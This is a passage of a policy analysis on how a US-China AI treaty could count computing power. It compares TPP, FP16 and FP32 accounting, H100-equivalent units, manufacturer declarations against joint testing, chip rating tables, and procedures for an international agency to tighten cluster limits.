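Suppose the parties set a common cap at the level of the GB300 fleet. China could keep 47 of its 71 systems under an FP16 rule and 37 under a memory rule. If the cap were instead the amount of training the Ascend fleet delivers and American developers used FP4, the United States could keep only 24 to 27 of its 79 racks. Negotiators on both sides could easily calculate these effects. TPP falls between the extremes, which is a political advantage, although it was not designed to do so.

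### How China counts

Chinese officials already publish national totals of computing power. They measure it in EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) and distinguish general computing on ordinary processors, "intelligent" computing on AI accelerators, and supercomputing. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, with 35 per cent of it intelligent computing.

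The number format varies between sources. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, converts all three kinds of computing to FP32 before adding them up. The AI computing market mostly uses FP16, and data centres rent out capacity by the "P", meaning one PFLOP/s in FP16. In their joint annual report on the Chinese market, the analyst firm IDC and the server maker Inspur use FP16 for AI accelerators and FP64 for ordinary servers.

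FP16 figures are easy to convert to TPP, since one EFLOPS in FP16 is 16 million TPP, or 1,010 H100-equivalents. Counting in FP16 works well for most of China's chips, because FP16 sets the TPP of the Ascend 910B, 910C and 950DT, and the H20 and H800 have the same TPP in FP16 as in FP8. But it would miss a third of a GB300's TPP, so the unit most familiar to Beijing would favour American owners of NVIDIA's newer chips.

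FP32 figures are much harder to convert, because a total "converted to FP32" could mean two things:

| Meaning of one EFLOPS in FP32 | Method | TPP, millions | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the FP16 speed | 2 EFLOPS in FP16 × 16 | 32 | 2,020 |
| The speed at which H100s actually run FP32 | 1,000,000 ÷ 67 = 14,925 chips | 236 | 14,925 |

China's target for intelligent computing, 105 EFLOPS, equals about 212,000 H100s under the first method and 1.6 million under the second.

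Officials put China's intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 and 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025, but Chinese data centres can't have grown almost ninefold in six months. A switch from FP32 to FP16 probably explains much of the jump, and the two figures may also cover different sets of machines. If the second figure is in FP16, it is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty declaration would have to list chip models and quantities, because nobody can calculate TPP from a national total in EFLOPS without knowing the format and the mix of chips.

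### A unit without a brand name

The draft treaty names its unit after an American chip, NVIDIA's H100. If Anyone Builds It fixes the unit at 15,840 TPP, so it wouldn't change if NVIDIA altered or discontinued the chip. Still, a Chinese negotiator might reasonably object to measuring Huawei's chips in a unit named after an NVIDIA product.

A unit of 16,000 TPP would avoid the problem with almost no change to the draft. It is 1 per cent larger than the draft's unit and equals one PFLOP/s in FP16, the "P" in which Chinese data centres already rent out compute. The cluster limit of 16 units would rise from 253,440 to 256,000 TPP, which would still allow 16 H100s and exclude a 17th. Wassenaar's units, MTOPS and WT, didn't refer to any company either.

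The choice of reference chip would matter more if the parties changed the formula. When the United States moved from CTP to APP, officials converted several minor limits by finding a chip that matched the old figure and calculating its APP. For a limit of 6 MTOPS, they chose Intel's 386 processor, whose APP rounded up to 0.00001 WT.

A memory limit set this way would depend on which chip the treaty used as the reference. Sixteen H100s have 54 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while the 20.3 Ascend 910Cs with the same TPP have 65 TB/s. China would therefore want the 910C as the reference, which would raise the limit by 21 per cent.

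### Makers' claims or joint tests

Wassenaar's members mostly relied on manufacturers' performance claims. Under APP, exporters had to assume that a computer could perform operations simultaneously if its maker claimed so in a manual or brochure. BIS uses the same test for TPP. According to the guide, an advantage of APP was that officials could usually calculate it from public sales literature without running a benchmark.

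GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised officials for relying on the Top500 list of supercomputers, whose entries come from the machines' owners or makers. The Commerce Department replied that the list's organisers checked entries at random, that Pentagon tests on comparable machines gave consistent results, and that a company caught overstating its machines' speed would lose credibility and sales.

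That defence fails under a treaty cap, where owners have a reason to understate speed. Ansari finds that Europe's current compute rules and past US rules depend on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Self-reporting therefore has no track record with parties who want low numbers.

Joint testing fits this situation because a test can show that a rating is too low. If China declared the 910C at 9,000 TPP and a joint laboratory reached 600 TFLOP/s in FP16, the rating would have to rise to at least 9,600. The treaty could use the highest of three figures: the maker's declaration, the best joint measurement, and a calculation from the number of matrix units and the clock speed. Organisations in both countries could help write the tests. American companies take part in MLPerf, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute leads AISBench, a benchmark for AI servers.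 But the rating tests should be simple timed multiplications, because a benchmark on a full model would bring back the disputes over software.

One of Wassenaar's rules would be dangerous to copy. The guide tells exporters to rate a computer at its shipped speed if only the manufacturer can unlock more, and to leave out spare processors that programmers can't use. That was reasonable when an American manufacturer could refuse to unlock a foreign customer's machine. Under a treaty, the maker and the owner may be on the same side, and Huawei could unlock its chips in every Chinese data centre overnight with a firmware update. A treaty should count disabled circuits, such as the H100's spare matrix units, unless the maker has permanently cut them off or inspectors are satisfied that they don't work.

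### One formula or a table of chips

A formula gives every new chip a rating on the day its specifications appear, and neither side can change one chip's rating as a favour. But a formula can still lead to disputes when experts lack the inputs or read them differently, as happened with CTP. The TPP formula already leaves open whether to count Huawei's vector units, how many bits a HiFloat4 number has, and whether a chip is one die or one package.

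With a conversion table, the parties would settle these questions once for each model and publish the result, so inspectors could identify a chip and look up its rating. The table could also include corrections that a formula can't, as APP did with its weights for vector processors. But a correction for the lower training performance of Ascends, such as rating them at 80 per cent of their TPP, would be a mistake because it would go out of date as soon as Huawei improved its software. The parties would also bargain over each entry, and one could delay a rival's product by refusing to agree on its rating.

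The two approaches can work together if the table only records the result of the formula and the evidence behind it. Four entries show how this might look:

| Chip | Device counted | Speed used, TFLOP/s | TPP | Units of 16,000 TPP | Status of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | One package | 990 in FP16 | 15,840 | 0.99 | Final, unless the spare circuits count |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | One package of two dies | 781 in FP16 | 12,500 | 0.78 | Needs a declaration or a test |
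| Google TPU 8i | One package | 10,100, taken as FP8 | 80,800 | 5.1 | Provisional, could fall by half |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | One wafer | 125,000, taken as dense FP16 | 2,000,000 | 125 | Provisional, could fall much further |

The last two entries use the highest plausible reading of the published figures. If the table used the lowest reading, or left out chips with uncertain figures, the owners of those chips would gain from secrecy.

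A chip with no published speed would need a default rating, which inspectors could base on its size. At the H100's performance density of 19.5, the 910C's 1,330 mm² of logic would rate about 25,900 TPP, twice its real figure, so Huawei would have a strong reason to declare the true one. The default would have to use the highest density of any chip in the table and rise whenever that density does. Otherwise, makers of the newest chips would get a lower rating by not declaring their chips' speeds.

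### Who changes the rule

The draft treaty would create an international agency, the ISIA, and leave parts of the definitions to annexes. The agency would assess the definition of a covered cluster and change it when needed. This would be more than a technical job, because Scher and colleagues' worry about algorithms means the agency could have to lower the limit from 16 units to 5 within a year. The definitions don't specify how the agency would make that decision or whether one country could block it.

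Requiring consensus would stop either side from changing the rule against the other's wishes, but it favours whichever side prefers the current rule. If Washington and Beijing both had a veto, the one with more to gain from small unmonitored clusters could keep the limit at 16 indefinitely. A state might also stop waiting for consensus and act alone, as the United States did when it changed its threshold in 2002.

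Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States, China and Russia, can change technical parts of its annexes without a full amendment if none of them objects within a set time. In 2019 they used this procedure to add new nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals, a year after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. Western states and Russia had each made proposals, and the changes took effect in June 2020. This shows that rivals can update a technical list together, but it was the first change to the list since the convention entered into force in 1997, while chipmakers release new models every year.

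A treaty could avoid part of this problem by using different procedures for different changes. The agency's technical staff could add a new chip to the table by applying the formula, and its provisional rating would take effect immediately. A state that objected could ask for a joint test, but the rating would stand in the meantime. Changes to the formula itself, such as a new way of counting skipped zeros, would need the consent of both major powers, because they would alter the ratings of chips that states already own. That effect can be large. GAO found that, of 29 computers Washington had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, all but one no longer needed a licence after the switch to the APP formula and a new threshold.

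How the limits change by default matters more than how the parties vote on them. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act allows changes to its compute threshold but has no automatic formula for them, while the compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. A treaty could lower the cluster limit every year unless both sides agreed to suspend the schedule, so neither side could block the tightening alone. Negotiators would find that harder to accept at the start, particularly as the threefold yearly gain from algorithms is an estimate. They could set a slower schedule, such as halving the limit every year, and have the agency compare it with measured progress. The limit would then fall from 16 units to 8 after one year, which the drafters already mention as a possible replacement, and to 4 after two. At that point a single B300 would use up most of the allowance,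 and the parties would have to decide whether to register individual chips.
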